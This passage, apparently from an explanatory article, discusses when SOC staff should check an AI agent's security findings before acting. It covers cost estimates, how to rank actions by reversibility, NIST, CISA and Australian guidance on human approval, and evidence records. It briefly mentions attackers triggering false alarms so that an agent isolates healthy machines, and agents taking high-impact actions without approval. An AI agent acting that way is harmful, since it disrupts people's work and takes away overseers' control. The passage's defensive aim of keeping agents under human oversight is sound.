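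The average cost is also $50 only if the reviewer is always right and no damage occurs during the check. If the reviewer instead catches 90 per cent of attacks and clears 80 per cent of harmless alerts, the top of the ranges that *SIR-Bench* gives for tier-2 analysts, the average cost rises to $616: $50 for the check, $180 for missed attacks and $386 for needless containment. This is still about a third of the cost of acting on or ignoring the finding without a check. The calculation requires the reviewer's mistakes to be independent of the agent's, and they may not be if the reviewer has read the agent's verdict.

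The AWS team weights detection nine times as heavily as rejection in its combined score for *SIR-Bench*, partly because a false alarm wastes analysts' time but does no direct security harm. That is true if an analyst reads the flag and dismisses it, but not if the agent responds by taking a working server offline.

By the same arithmetic, leaving a closed alert unchecked costs 0.0004 × $50,000 = $20 on average, which is less than the $50 cost of checking it. Checking one is worthwhile only if a missed attack would cost more than $125,000, as it might on the server that controls every account in a company.

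This conclusion depends on the agent missing only 3 attacks in 100. If it missed more than about 7, checking every closure would be worthwhile. A test in which the agent misses 3 of 100 staged attacks cannot rule that out, because the true miss rate could be as high as 8.5 per cent. If it misses 9 of 300, the upper limit falls to about 5.6 per cent, and the team has better grounds for leaving most closures unchecked.

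### Matching the check to the action

Most SOCs cannot put a reliable dollar figure on every alert, but they can sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether they could undo it.

| Action | If the finding is wrong | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich an alert, for example with the machine's owner | It may mislead an analyst, who can correct it | No separate check each time; attach the source and recheck a sample |
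| Close an alert | Anyone can reopen it, but probably nobody will | Staged attacks and risk-weighted rechecks; an individual check where a miss would be very costly |
| Isolate a machine | Staff can reconnect it, but work stops in the meantime | A person confirms the machine and reads the decisive record, unless the SOC has approved this kind of isolation in advance |
| Accuse a person or notify a regulator | Nobody can fully undo it | An investigation from the raw evidence, a second reader and management's approval |

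The risk of enrichment can depend on the lookup method. Searching for a file's hash on a reputation service reveals little, but uploading a confidential file to an outside service permanently discloses its contents. The SOC should therefore treat such an upload as an irreversible action.

A team can make closing an alert more reversible by having software reopen it when a related alert appears on the same machine or account. The team also has to keep the underlying logs, because an analyst who reopens an alert after its logs expire will have little to investigate.

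The threshold for isolating a machine depends on the machine. It is only 0.4 per cent for an office laptop if a needless isolation costs $200, but 29 per cent for a busy web server if it costs $20,000. The agent on the university's SQL-injection ticket recommended isolation because of a request for an image, and a quick look at the request showed that isolation was unnecessary. The reviewer also has to confirm that it is the right machine, because isolating the wrong one interrupts somebody's work and leaves the intruder connected.

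Accusing a person needs much stronger evidence, and repeated review of the same alert may not provide it. If an agent's flag has a 3.6 per cent chance of being real, and the reviewer who catches 90 per cent of attacks and clears 80 per cent of harmless alerts also calls it malicious, the probability rises to only 14 per cent. If a second reviewer with the same error rates agrees, and their mistakes are independent, it rises to 43 per cent, so the activity is still more likely to be harmless than malicious.

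Confirming that an attack happened does not establish who carried it out. In FIN-22, the intruder used a technician's stolen password, so the logs show the technician's account. Before anyone accuses the technician, an investigator needs evidence of who was using the account, such as where the login came from and whether the technician was at work at the time.

Notifying a regulator differs because delay can also do harm, and a legal deadline may pass before the investigation ends. The organisation can send an initial notice that separates what it has confirmed from what it is still investigating, then update it. A person should check each confirmed statement against the records, since the regulator and the public may rely on it.

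### Attacks that move faster than the check

An obvious objection to checking first is that the attacker may finish before the analyst does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Revision 3 of SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, in April 2025. In it, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) warn that deliberately delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. A slow check creates the same risk. In guidance on AI for cyber defence from 27 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that attackers' use of AI leaves defenders less warning and less time to respond, though it gives no figures.

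The SOC can often answer this objection by taking a reversible action first and checking the finding afterwards. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and isolating a laptop for that long costs $100. If a flag has a 3.6 per cent chance of being real, isolating first wastes an average of 0.964 × $100 = $96. Waiting for the check costs an average of $1,800 times the share of the damage that would occur during those 15 minutes. Isolating first is cheaper if that share is more than about 5 per cent.

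Ransomware, which encrypts files and can spread quickly, may well pass that test, but an intruder who is slowly exploring a network may not. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in the Hugging Face intrusion, more than eleven hours passed between the first time files were read and the first time code was run, so a 15-minute check of the first step would have done little harm. On a server where even a brief interruption costs $2,000, waiting is better at this probability however fast the attack is, because isolating the server without checking would cost an average of $1,928 in needless interruptions.

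A reversible action can still do lasting harm. Reconnecting a machine does not undo what happened while it was offline, which matters if the machine controls equipment in a factory or hospital. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to make the agent isolate healthy machines. The SOC can limit both risks by listing the machines that the agent may isolate, ending each isolation after a set time unless a person extends it, and capping the number of isolations per hour. It should also practise reconnecting machines to make sure it can reverse an isolation when needed.

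An analyst should check the finding before anyone wipes a computer, deletes records or restores an old copy of a system. Isolating the computer gives the analyst time to read the evidence and limits the harm an intruder can do in the meantime.

### Official guidance on approval

In SP 800-61, Nelson and colleagues recommend a preliminary review of each new incident report to verify that an incident has occurred, then estimating its severity and urgency. They advise prioritising incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected systems, the stage of the attack and how easily the organisation could recover, rather than by order of arrival. The guidance is voluntary for private organisations and covers incident response in general rather than AI agents.

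The guide recommends letting incident handlers choose containment actions by hand, either instead of or alongside automatic containment. It lists automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, only as an option to consider. Policies should also state who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and senior leaders may keep the decision to shut down a critical service.

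Contacting police or regulators is one of the most serious actions a finding can lead to. Nelson and colleagues recommend doing so only under criteria in the response plan, with management's approval, and through designated people. They also recommend telling human resources when malicious activity by an insider "has occurred". An agent's suspicion does not meet that standard, though their guide accepts that human resources may become involved while an employee is only under suspicion.

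*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies that CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May, applies similar rules to agents. It recommends that no agent carry out a high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, without prior human approval. Under the guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether they can reverse it.

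The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule agents out of much of a SOC's work, since security logs contain sensitive information and wrongly closing an alert can hide an intrusion. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of 27 May describes AI triaging alerts and carrying out several response plans at once, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. The two documents are easiest to reconcile if a SOC starts with enrichment and other read-only work, then gives the agent more authority as test results justify it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended this gradual approach again on 24 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion.

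The May guidance on cyber defence is somewhat unclear about whether a laptop can be isolated autonomously. It recommends human approval for actions that change a system's state, which isolation does, but allows autonomous actions that are narrow, reversible and approved beforehand. A sensible reading is that managers can approve a specific kind of isolation in advance, but a person must decide on anything outside that approval at the time.

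Other Australian government advice puts less weight on prior approval. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* gives the example of a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which an agent runs autonomously while people watch and intervene when necessary. This suits reversible actions better than accusations or notifications, because intervening can't undo an email that has already reached a regulator.

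The six agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and adding human approval when they are high. As with majority votes, agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

NIST is also developing guidance specifically on AI. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, describes AI sorting alerts and suggesting responses during an attack, but also warns that AI can be confidently wrong. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the draft calls for a named person to be responsible for an AI system's actions and for a clear rule about who approves defensive actions that AI helped choose.

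Approval works only if the approver has time to think. At the rates in the opening example, someone asked to approve containment for every flag would receive 28 requests for each real attack. The Australian Signals Directorate lists oversight fatigue among the risks of using AI, and an approver who has rejected 27 requests in a row may barely read the next. Analysts should check flags before they become requests, so that each request can include the machine's name, the decisive record, the most plausible harmless explanation, and how to undo the action.

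### Records and evidence

Nelson and colleagues recommend recording what people do during an investigation and protecting the integrity of those records. Organisations should limit access to the records, partly because they may name users suspected of wrongdoing. They should also collect data about the incident and keep track of where the data came from and who has handled it. Most malware incidents don't need a formal chain of custody, which documents every transfer of evidence, but investigators should consider early whether a prosecution is possible.

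When AI contributed to a decision, the file should contain the original log records as well as the agent's report and trace. A colleague, court or regulator may need to examine the evidence itself, not just the agent's interpretation of it. The file should also show who checked which claims, what they found, who approved the action and when. If the SOC acted before the check was complete, it should record that too, so that nobody later mistakes a precaution for a confirmed finding.

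The six agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also recommend keeping a human-readable record of which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. They acknowledge that such logs can be large and repetitive, so a SOC may not be able to keep everything. It can keep full traces longest for cases where the agent took an action or closed an alert on an important system, because someone is most likely to reopen those.
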